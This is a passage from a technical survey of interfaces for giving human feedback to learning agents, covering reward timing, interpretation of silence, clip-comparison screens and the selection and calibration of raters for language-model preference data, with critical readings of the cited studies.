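A better score to show is how well the learned reward function predicts the trainer's own choices. The trainer could compare some new pairs of clips that the algorithm doesn't learn from, and the graph could show the percentage of those choices that the reward function predicted correctly. Even a perfect reward function would not reach 100%. If a trainer picks their usual favourite 89% of the time for every pair, they will give the same answer twice in about 80% of repeated questions (0.89² + 0.11²), and no prediction can be right more than 89% of the time. Predictable answers would also raise the score, so a trainer who wanted a higher one could simply pick the faster clip every time.

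Blind comparisons would be harder to manipulate. The interface could show one clip from an older version of the agent and one from the current version, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is better. The trainer couldn't deliberately favour the current version without being able to tell the two apart. If the trainer chooses the current version in 15 of 20 pairs, the agent has probably improved, since two equally good versions would produce a result at least that favourable only about 2% of the time. But the result shows only whether the agent looks better to the trainer, so a robot hand that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball would also win these comparisons.

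## Controls and timing for giving reward

When a trainer presses the approval key, the learning algorithm receives only a number and a time, from which it must infer which action the trainer meant and how good that action was. If the trainer presses nothing, the silence could mean approval, disapproval or inattention. A different control can remove some of this ambiguity, but it may take more effort to use or introduce new errors.

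### Which action a press is about

People take time to notice an action, evaluate it and press a key. Knox and Stone judged from experience that people can respond to individual actions that come several seconds apart, but not to several per second. In fast tasks, TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the trainer's delay, and each action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

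Suppose each action lasts 0.5 seconds, the trainer responds after a delay that is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the trainer presses a key at 2.0 seconds. The trainer must have been responding to something that happened between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds.

| Action | Overlap with that period | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 seconds | None | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |
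| 1.5 to 2.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |

If TAMER had predicted a reward of 0.2 for the earlier of these two actions and −0.4 for the later one, its prediction for the press is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.1. An approval worth 1 gives an error of 1.1, and the agent adjusts its estimates for both actions, though one of them probably didn't deserve it. Over many presses this tends to average out, because the action the trainer is responding to is always in the period and its neighbours vary. It won't if a bad action always follows a good one.

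In Mountain Car, where the agent acts several times a second, Knox and Stone assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so each press applied to three or four actions. The rule fails if the designer misjudges the delay. In the example above, a trainer who took 1.2 seconds would have been responding to the action that began at 0.5 seconds, but the rule gives that action no credit. The rule also can't handle praise meant for the next action, because it only credits earlier ones.

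### Slowing down when unsure

An agent can also give its trainer more time. Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, tested a virtual dog that walked more slowly when it was unsure of its next step. Trainers rewarded and punished it until it learned commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". The researchers measured its uncertainty by entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

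Each p is the probability, given the feedback so far, that a particular action is the best one. The dog's pace followed from H:

seconds per step = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10 × (H − 0.5)))

| Probabilities of the possible actions | H | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 25% each for four actions | 1.39 | 2.00 |

Sixty people each trained two dogs. Some dogs took 0.5 seconds for every step, some took 2 seconds, and the rest adapted their pace. The adaptive dogs learned in less time than the slow dogs, with a similar number of steps. They needed fewer steps than the fast dogs, with no significant difference in time. Trainers gave the adaptive dogs more feedback when the dogs were walking slowly.

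Peng and colleagues conclude that the adaptive dog "dominates" the others. But they didn't compare it with a dog that always took one second per step, which might also have combined some advantages of the fast and slow dogs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that linking speed to uncertainty helped. In a preliminary test of fixed speeds, slower dogs received more feedback. That result makes it more likely that people who saw Sophie's gaze gave more guidance at uncertain moments partly because the robot waited longer.

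Trainers who knew beforehand that the dog's speed reflected its confidence gave more feedback than those who got no explanation, but their dogs learned about equally well. Of the people with a preference, 73% favored a constant speed because they found the dog easier to predict or control. A dog that speeds up when confident also moves fast when it is confidently wrong, which leaves the trainer less time to catch the mistake.

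*Let's Do the Time Warp Again* also addresses the difference between human and computer speeds, with a system that lets a person choose the agent's actions during critical moments of training.

### What silence means

TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that this wastes information. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. If a trainer only punishes mistakes, the dog can infer from a lack of punishment that it acted correctly.

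Loftin and colleagues had people teach a virtual agent, usually a dog, to run towards objects, such as rats, that appeared at the edges of the screen. They classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

| Trainer usually responds to | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
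|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
| Correct actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Incorrect actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

The researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, which probably explains why so many gave only rewards. The meaning of silence therefore depends on who the trainers are, and seems to depend less on what the agent looks like, since people used similar strategies for a dog and a robot.

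The researchers describe a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they think is correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one they think is incorrect with probability μ₋. This gives

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence after an incorrect action) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋.

Suppose the trainer misjudges 5% of actions and gives no feedback on the agent's last action, which the agent thinks had an even chance of being correct.

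| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silence if correct | Silence if incorrect | Chance it was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

The agent doesn't start out knowing which kind of trainer it has, but it can learn this from situations where explicit feedback has already shown it the right action. Suppose it considers all three kinds equally likely, then makes a move it knows is wrong, and the trainer stays silent. The probability that the trainer mostly rewards rises from 33% to 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14 + 0.10) = 78%. If the trainer is also silent after a move the agent is unsure about, the chance that the move was correct falls from 50% to about 25%.

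Loftin and colleagues' full algorithm, I-SABL, allows any values of μ₊ and μ₋. It estimates the behaviour the trainer wants, finds which values would explain when the trainer gave no feedback, uses them to improve the estimate, and repeats this until the estimate stops changing.

In a study with volunteers, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one agent. Nearly all participants had experience with dogs, so the group suited the algorithm unusually well. With simulated trainers in a larger task, I-SABL needed 69 steps to identify the desired behaviour when the trainer mostly rewarded, against 153 for the version that ignored silence. When the trainer both rewarded and punished, the figures were 44 and 47. An algorithm that assumed the opposite strategy usually failed to learn the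 task.

An algorithm that infers a trainer's strategy can misread silence if the trainer changes strategy or stops paying attention. Most people kept to one strategy, but one person planned to tolerate mistakes at first and punish them later, which would change what silence meant. If a trainer who mostly rewards leaves the room, the algorithm will take every silence as disapproval and may unlearn good behaviour.

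A separate control can prevent this. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), visitors to the Amsterdam science museum trained a Super Mario agent and could press the space bar to stop training and freeze what the agent had learned. Designers can also tell trainers what silence will mean, instead of leaving the algorithm to infer it.

### Buttons, sliders, voices and faces

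| Control | What it adds | Main source of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | Quick approval or disapproval | Wrong or late presses |
| Slider or other continuous signal | Strength of approval, at every step | Scales that differ between people and drift over time |
| Voice | Words that can name an action | Misheard or ambiguous speech |
| Face | Feedback without extra effort | Expressions that have nothing to do with the agent |

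Trainers make mistakes even with only two keys. Loftin and colleagues estimate that their volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong 8.5% of the time, and one volunteer reported "hitting the wrong buttons" at first. The researchers' algorithms use only the last press for each action, so trainers can correct a slip straight away. But trainers can't press repeatedly to show stronger approval, as they can with TAMER.

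A continuous control can record the strength of feedback without repeated presses. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer gives feedback on a continuous scale at every decision, and the agent combines it with whatever reward the task provides. A second neural network learns to predict the feedback and eventually replaces the trainer. But a continuous control also sends a value when the trainer isn't paying attention, and people may not use the scale consistently.

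Suppose a trainer scores a good move 0.8 and a mediocre one 0.5 early in the session, then scores the same moves 0.4 and 0.1 later, after the trainer's standards have risen. A network trained to predict the exact scores would settle on about 0.6 and 0.3, which is too low at first and too high later, even though the trainer always preferred the good move. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts real-time feedback into preferences and learns from those. Comparing moves made around the same time would remove this drift, but a preference doesn't record how much better the good move was, which is the detail a continuous control is supposed to add.

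Trainers can use speech to tell an agent what to do as well as how well it did. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) presents an agent that takes spoken advice about actions and uses a simple physics model to respond as people expect. In the study, people trained this agent and a rival, and answered questions about working with each. The researchers argue that learning speed alone is not enough to judge such a system, since an agent can learn quickly and still frustrate its trainer.

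Facial expressions could provide feedback when people stop pressing keys. In the Super Mario study, key presses increased early in training and then fell sharply. The researchers had led half the visitors to believe that the agent would also learn from their faces. Afterwards, they trained a neural network to tell approval from disapproval using two seconds of video around each key press, and tested it on people who were not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

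| Instructions | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Use keys | 66% | 73% |
| Use keys and facial expressions | 70% | 78% |

People exaggerated their expressions when they thought the agent could see them, and competition also made their faces more expressive. The network's task was easier than it would be in practice because it received only moments when someone had pressed a key. It did not have to distinguish smiles about the agent from smiles about something else, such as a sibling at the next table.

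Li and colleagues then replaced the key presses in the recordings with the network's predictions and trained new agents on them. In three of the four groups, these agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. Those from the group with the most readable faces scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the correct approvals and disapprovals. Both scores are low, since finishing a level is worth 100 points. Agents trained on the original key presses, which also carried different weights, recovered from a mid-session drop in performance, but agents given only correct approvals and disapprovals did not. A system that reads faces may therefore need to recognise how strongly people feel as well as whether they approve.

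Asking for expressions may also distract some trainers. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the instruction significantly harmed training by female visitors, especially girls under 13. This finding comes from a subgroup analysis, so it needs a separate test.

The same short paper reports that the leaderboard significantly improved the agents (p = 0.035), although an earlier analysis of these visitors found only tiny, non-significant differences. The 2020 analysis grouped agents by the highest level they usually reached. Because that level results from training, comparing agents within these groups can't cleanly isolate the leaderboard's effect.

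### A separate control for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed separating guidance from judgements of past actions, which led to the right-click that let people guide Sophie towards an object.

Suppose the robot has six possible actions, two of which use the bowl, and one of those two is correct. If it chooses at random, it has a one-in-six chance of being right. A click on the bowl raises this to one in two. The click also doesn't count as praise for the robot's last action. The trainer only has to know which object comes next, not the exact action.

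Thomaz and colleagues found that guidance improved Sophie's learning. Peng and colleagues cite a later experiment with a real robot in which guidance helped more as the number of possible states grew. This makes sense because a robot with more states to explore wastes more time on random choices.

The same approach works for encouragement. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a button for motivating the robot in another experiment, trainers used the reward control less for that purpose. But with each extra control, trainers have more to learn and more options to choose from while the agent keeps moving.

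### Judging the last action or recommending the next

In some systems, trainers recommend actions instead of judging them. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods in Mountain Car. Ten people judged the car's last action by pressing a key for agree or disagree. Another ten recommended accelerating left or right next, and the car did so. Both groups had about half a second per step to respond, and could choose not to.

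People who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as people who judged actions, so the judges can't have been right much more than half the time. Random presses would be right about as often. The researchers had explained the best strategy to everyone, so the judges' low accuracy is unlikely to come from not understanding the task.

Bignold and colleagues suggest that delay explains the gap. Suppose the car is rolling right and the best action is to keep accelerating right. The agent accelerates left, and the trainer presses "disagree". By the time the press arrives, the agent has switched to accelerating right, so the trainer punishes a correct action. A late recommendation to go right would still be correct, because the best action usually stays the same for several steps. This explanation fits the finding that recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the valley,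 where the best action changes.

The experiment therefore compared recommendations with judgements that had no correction for delay. If the agent had divided each judgement among recent actions, as TAMER does, the gap might have been smaller.

People who recommended actions also gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037). They responded to a larger share of the steps too, but this difference is less certain (p = 0.11). The researchers count it as significant because they set the threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of another of their comparisons.

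A recommendation can carry more information than a judgement. Choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits, while a yes or no conveys one. But to recommend an action, the trainer has to know what the agent should do. Knox and Stone point out that people can sometimes tell that an agent did well or badly without knowing why, in which case they can judge what it did but can't recommend an action.

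### Saying how to improve an action

A relative correction, such as "more to the left", asks for less knowledge than a recommendation and gives more information than "bad". Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, used such corrections to teach a four-legged robot to reach a goal without hitting anything. The trainer says whether the robot's direction is already right, should turn clockwise or should turn anticlockwise. A neural network learns to predict the correction, and the robot applies it repeatedly:

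new direction = current direction + predicted correction

If the robot is heading 50 degrees away from the best direction, it might turn by 20 degrees, then another 20, and then by less as the network predicts that the heading is nearly right. The network can make these predictions in situations the trainer never saw, so the trainer doesn't have to keep correcting the robot.

In simulations, Schiavi and colleagues needed 350 to 500 corrections for this task, and almost ten times as many labels when the trainer could only say whether a direction was good or bad. The difference makes sense because they counted any direction within 20 degrees of the best one as good, so the label "bad" leaves 320 of the 360 degrees possible, while the correction "clockwise" leaves only about 160. In a simplified game of billiards, training with corrections took a fifth as many labels as training with good-or-bad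 judgments.

Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons, so the results don't show how well people would do with each control. In a practical test, the researchers gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, less than five seconds each, and the trained robot then crossed real obstacle courses with few collisions. But they were experts in their own system, and ordinary trainers may be slower or less accurate.

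Corrections can also adapt a trained robot to a preference or a change. After about 500 corrections, the simulated robot passed obstacles on the side its trainer preferred 96% of the time. When a tilted sensor cut its success rate from 93% to 72%, 500 corrections raised it to 82%.

The corrections didn't help when the robot moved to a very different building with doorways and narrow corridors. Its success rate fell from 68% to 65% when corrections could turn it by at most 60 degrees, and to 61% when they could turn it by up to 180. A program that knew the right directions reached 93% with the larger limit, so the robot needed large turns that it had not learned to make correctly. Each predicted correction takes the robot further from the directions its trainer has commented on, and the network's predictions become less reliable. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect new feedback on the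 corrected actions and limit how far the robot can turn. Relative corrections also need actions with a natural order. A trainer can tell a robot to turn further left, but can't give a similar correction when it has picked up the eggs instead of the spoon.

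## Screens for comparing an agent's behaviours

Trainers who compare recorded clips don't have to react before the agent's next action, so the learning algorithm doesn't have to infer which moment a key press refers to. It still has to infer what made one clip better than the other, usually from a single key press.

### Two clips and four answers

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues answered each comparison with the arrow keys, pressing left or right for the better clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". The software stores an answer as two shares, one for each clip, that add up to 1. The algorithm then adjusts the learned rewards to bring its predicted probabilities closer to those shares.

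Suppose the learned reward function gives the left clip 3 points and the right clip 1. The logistic rule then gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88 that the trainer will choose the left clip. If we ignore the allowance for random answers, training adjusts the two-point gap in proportion to the left clip's stored share minus 0.88.

| Answer | Stored shares | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 and 0 | +0.12 (slightly wider) |
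| Right | 0 and 1 | −0.88 (much narrower) |
| Tie | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.38 (narrower) |
| Can't tell | Nothing | None |

A trainer who presses "tie" out of confusion teaches the algorithm that the two clips are equally good. Pressing "can't tell" avoids this error but leaves gaps in the data where clips are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to press "can't tell" only when truly confused. For a pendulum that could swing out of view, they also told contractors to rate a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen as better than one they couldn't see.

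Video clips also leave out information that matters to the task. The standard robot tasks penalise large motor forces, but those forces aren't visible in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. Contractors also couldn't see what happened before or after a clip. Their instructions told them to judge only what they saw, which steers people towards the partial return model. In a racing game, people nevertheless tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This helped because the agent rarely passed one by chance. The agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score.

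### Length, speed, order and strength

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which covered between 15 and 60 of the agent's actions depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. A program gave the answers in that test, so clips don't help only by making the scene easier for people to understand. However, the agent never learned to pass the first level of the game Qbert from human feedback, and the researchers suspect that the game's short clips were confusing.

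The Atari clips showed 25 actions in 1.7 seconds. Playing them at double speed would save less than a second on a comparison that takes three to five seconds, and the trainer might miss a mistake. Slow motion would make mistakes easier to see but could make a jerky movement look smooth. Both clips should at least play at the same speed, or the trainer may prefer a robot that looks faster only because of the playback. The researchers do not report testing different speeds.

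The order of the clips matters if trainers favour one side. Suppose a trainer who sees no difference picks the left clip 60% of the time. If the newest version of the agent always appears on the left, the algorithm will wrongly rate it ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points higher than the older one. Choosing the sides at random turns this bias into noise, and repeating some pairs with the sides swapped lets the designer measure the bias.

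The stored shares could also record the strength of a preference. A "slightly better" button might store 0.75 and 0.25, which gives the algorithm a target gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points. In the example above, that answer would narrow the two-point gap, while a plain "left" would widen it. But the designer has to decide which shares "slightly" should store, and trainers may not agree. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

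### Sorting clips into groups

Comparing two clips at a time is slow, and the trainer can't choose which clips come up. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets trainers compare whole groups. The software lines up movements that unfold at different speeds, measures how similar they are, and repeatedly merges similar clips into larger clusters. A circular chart shows single clips on the inside and larger clusters further out. Clicking on a cluster loads its videos into one of two groups. The trainer can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, then say which group is better.

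Coloured lines on the chart show past comparisons, and grey lines suggest new ones. To choose its suggestions, the software trains three reward functions and measures how much they disagree about pairs of clips:

score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

If the disagreement is 0.6 between the groups and 0.2 within them, two groups of four score 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A group of eight and a group of four score 0.6 / (2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so the software ranks the equal groups higher.

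One judgement about groups produces many preferences. If a trainer sorts eight clips into four good ones and four bad ones, every good clip beats every bad one, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 preferences. Ranking all eight would give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28. The 16 preferences from sorting carry less information than 16 separate comparisons could, because there are only 70 ways to split eight clips into a good four and a bad four, while 16 separate comparisons could turn out in 65,536 ways. If the software has already formed the groups and the trainer only picks the better one, there are only two possible answers.

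The pairs also tend to be wrong together, because they all come from one answer. Suppose a trainer picks the better group 90% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are nine to one. An algorithm that treats the 16 pairs as independent evidence would calculate odds of 9¹⁶ to one, or nearly two quadrillion to one. Kompatscher and colleagues tried using every pair, but the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. The team switched to sampling only as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group, with each clip appearing at least once. In this example that leaves four pairs and odds of 6,561 to one, which is still far too high. Giving each of the four pairs a quarter of the usual weight would bring the odds back to nine to one.

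### Ten experts and a simulated explorer

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both kinds of screen to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right. After half an hour of learning to use the screens, they gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each, and the agent learned from their answers between rounds. The researchers balanced the order, so presumably half the group began with each screen.

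The final policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with the groupwise screen and 648 with the pairwise one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groupwise screen produced the better policy for seven of the ten experts. If the screens were equally good, a result at least that favourable would happen about 17% of the time. Luck in training could also explain much of the gap, because Hopper policies trained with the same method often differed by several hundred points in the researchers' simulations. Training several policies on each expert's answers would have reduced this problem without taking more of the experts' time.

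The experts gave 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise screen than with the pairwise screen, and nine of the ten gave more. This count includes all the pairs generated from each group judgement, so it doesn't mean that the experts made 86.7% more decisions. By the task's true reward, 10.8% of the groupwise preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. The experts rated the groupwise screen as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The expert who trained the study's best policy used the groupwise screen to do it, but still found the pairwise screen "less cognitively demanding".

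The paper's headline result, a 69% improvement in the final policies, comes from simulations of six tasks with programs in place of human trainers. One program compared single pairs chosen by the software, another compared groups chosen by the software, and the third, a simulated explorer, chose its own groups. The table shows average rewards in the three walking and running tasks, followed by two results across all six tasks.

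| | Single pairs | Groups chosen by the software | Groups chosen by the explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Preferences produced | 400 | 1,209 | 690 |
| Rescaled reward with equal numbers of preferences | 0.582 | −0.003 | 0.920 |

The simulated explorer did significantly better overall than single pairs (p = 0.009). But it used the groups' true average rewards to choose comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. A person has to judge the groups by eye, and the ten experts mostly followed the software's suggestions. The simulations may therefore overstate how much a real user would gain.

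The 69% figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled the rewards to combine the six tasks, and a percentage increase has no clear meaning on a scale where a method can average less than zero. In Hopper, the explorer's reward was 68% higher than that of single pairs, but in two of the easier tasks it was only about 1% higher.

### Showing each clip's return

Kompatscher and colleagues hid the predicted rewards to avoid influencing people. In the *Residual Reward Models* experiment, by contrast, the five volunteers saw each clip's total reward while they taught a simulated robot arm to open a window. The budget was 400 comparisons. Volunteers pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, or the space bar for a tie, but the researchers asked them to avoid ties and use the totals when they couldn't decide.

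Numbers on the screen changed people's preferences in the delivery game. The volunteers sometimes preferred the clip with the lower total, which the paper presents as evidence that the display doesn't make people simply report the score. But the paper doesn't report how often they followed the number, and it had no comparison group that worked without the display. If 100 of the 400 pairs were too close to call and the volunteers used the totals to decide those, a quarter of the supposedly human feedback would have come from the task's reward function.

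The totals came from the true reward. If there were no true reward to show, a designer would have to show the agent's predicted reward, and trainers who used it to decide difficult pairs would be confirming the agent's mistakes. It would be more honest for trainers to mark those pairs as ties or skip them.

### Several kinds of feedback on one screen

Trainers may find it frustrating to say only which clip is better when they can see exactly where a robot went wrong. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a configurable screen that also lets them rate a clip with a slider or drag several clips into order. Trainers can pause at a bad action and choose a better one, demonstrate the task, or brush over the parts of the image that matter. The researchers had not yet tested the screen in a large user study. They cite an earlier experiment in which 20 people taught a robot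 using several kinds of feedback. The robot performed better, but some kinds of feedback were not intuitive, and people got frustrated when the robot ignored them.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lets trainers compare clips overall or on separate qualities, such as a car's speed and its safety. Trainers can also rate clips, mark the key moments in a long task, or show the agent which objects matter. For the last of these, the software outlines every object it detects, and the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. The project collected feedback on 30 tasks from crowdworkers, but its large-scale experiments used only comparisons.

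Combining these answers is difficult because some kinds are more reliable than others. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) multiply the difference between two scores by a number β before applying the logistic rule. An option that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.2. If the algorithm assumes a β of 1 and someone's demonstrations are noisy enough to fit a β of 0.2, it will learn too much from their mistakes.

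Ghosal and colleagues estimate the rationality parameter β separately for each type of feedback, by first asking people to give feedback for a few known reward functions. This improved reward learning in simulations and in a user study. When a good estimate isn't available, they advise assuming too much noise rather than too little. They also found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people make many errors, so which one the screen should offer depends on the user.

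A more recent test, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), gives only mixed support for combining feedback types. The researchers simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description, trained a separate reward function on each type, and averaged all six. The combination did as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, but in Walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Preliminary experiments suggested that selected combinations work better than all six together.

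The combination still had an advantage, since each of its six reward functions had learned from its own set of about 10,000 pieces of feedback. The test also didn't account for the effort each type of feedback takes. Describing a whole category of behaviour was generally the most effective type in the simulations, but it could take a person much longer than comparing two clips, which takes a few seconds. Programs gave all the feedback, so the results can't show whether people would choose the right tool for each problem or waste time deciding.

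### When the measures disagree

The same interface can look good or bad depending on what researchers measure. In Kompatscher and colleagues' simulations, letting the software choose the groups produced by far the most preferences. But when the researchers gave every method the same number of preferences, this method produced the worst policies, significantly worse than those from single pairs (p = 0.035), because each of its preferences was less useful.

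The time a groupwise screen saves depends on whether learning time is counted. At the experts' average rates, 21 minutes on the groupwise screen yielded as many preferences as 39 minutes on the pairwise one. If the groupwise screen takes more than 18 extra minutes to learn, a trainer who needs only one such session would finish sooner with the simpler pairwise screen. Someone who trains agents every week would soon make up the extra learning time.

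Judging interfaces by how often people's answers agree with the true reward can favour one that asks easy questions. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. Nearly everyone will correctly say that standing is better than lying on the ground, but a robot that learns only this will stand still. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still, and people may make more mistakes on such comparisons. The experts' lower error rate with the groupwise screen could be partly due to easier questions, since they could choose groups that were obviously different.

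A learned reward function that correlates strongly with the true one doesn't guarantee a good policy. In Metz and colleagues' 2025 simulations, the four-legged Ant performed poorly with such reward functions, while a simulated humanoid with less correlated ones did nearly as well as an expert agent.

The damage from wrong answers also depends on which answers are wrong. In simulations in *Residual Reward Models*, a robot arm had to press a button. When the program giving the answers reversed 10% of them at random, including easy ones, a standard algorithm succeeded only 16% of the time, and at 15% it almost always failed. When the errors fell mainly on close pairs, another standard algorithm succeeded 72% of the time. An algorithm that started from a rough hand-written reward function succeeded 99% of the time with 10% of the answers reversed. An interface with a slightly higher error rate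 may therefore produce a better agent if its users err mainly on pairs where the choice hardly matters.

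## Training and equipping people who rate language models

People can compare two clips of a simulated robot in a few seconds, but comparing two answers from a language model takes longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averaging roughly 1,000 words of conversation and answers each. Raters may also have to check facts, read code, or weigh a useful answer against a safer one. Developers therefore select and train their raters and give them written rules.

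### Choosing and preparing raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a language model that followed users' instructions. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers from best to worst, and wrote replies to delicate requests. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers did the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also looked for an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They didn't apply these cut-offs strictly, and they made the final choice subjectively.

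The raters went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing. At one stage they asked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required raters to guess how people would use the answer. The researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

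More recent projects formally test their raters. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI tutors behave, raters read definitions of 11 kinds of risk and studied three worked examples of each: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then labelled 30 practice items (15 for crowdworkers) and discussed their disagreements. They could start work only after matching at least 80% of the reference answers. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, set the same pass mark and retrained anyone who fell short. Its expert raters practised on English examples, so passing showed that they understood the guidelines, but not that they could apply them in the language they would be rating.

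A short test passes some weak raters and fails some good ones. If the pass mark is 24 out of 30, a rater who would match 70% of the reference answers in the long run has a 16% chance of passing, and one who would match 85% has a 15% chance of failing. With only 15 items and the same 80% pass mark, the weaker rater's chance of passing rises to 30%.

The reference answers can also be wrong. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project on Russian-language models, supervisors read a candidate's comments whenever a score differed from the reference. A comment can show whether the candidate misread the guideline or noticed something missing from the reference answer. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) has two raters score the same ten answers from 0 to 3, then discuss every gap of two points or more. *Thomson* (2026) recommends using a language model to look for vague definitions and missing cases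 in the guideline before any rater sees it. Raters should then work independently, discuss their disagreements and help revise the guideline before the main job begins.

Most of these projects built tests for language models rather than collecting preferences to train them. Companies publish much less about training data. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The early weeks are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of those batches than later ones.

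Developers can keep checking raters once they start work. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently and explain their choice in one or two sentences. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify such explanations. It found that 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines, while 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers attribute this to their instruction to focus on substance. But the raters knew what they were supposed to judge, and a rater swayed by a confident tone would probably still write that the answer was more accurate.

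### Why agreement is not correctness

Projects often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement in *HelpSteer2* (2024) was low at first. The vendor removed ratings by people who often disagreed with others, and the researchers kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. Kappa for helpfulness then reached 0.706. Wang and colleagues also kept the three closest ratings and report a kappa of 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering.

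Suppose five people compare two answers on Wang and colleagues' scale, which runs from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Three people miss a false claim in the second answer and give it a 2. The other two look the claim up and give −2 and −3. The filter keeps the three 2s and discards the scores from the only people who checked. The remaining ratings agree perfectly, but they favour the answer with the false claim. The filter would have helped if the two outliers had been careless instead, but it can't distinguish between these cases.

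Wang and colleagues also drop any pair for which even the three closest scores differ by more than 2. This rule can never exclude a pair with five ratings, even if the raters chose their scores at random, because at least three of the five must favour the same answer, and scores on the same side of the scale differ by at most 2.

Guidelines can lead raters to make the same mistake. If a guideline tells people to prefer answers that cite a source, they may all prefer an answer with an invented citation. Calibration tests would make this worse, because a rater who looked up the citation would disagree with the reference ratings and might fail. Vendors may also shape the ratings. In Wang and colleagues' study, raters from one vendor tended to call an answer "better", while those from another clustered around "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the vendors trained people differently,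 although the second group may also have had easier prompts.

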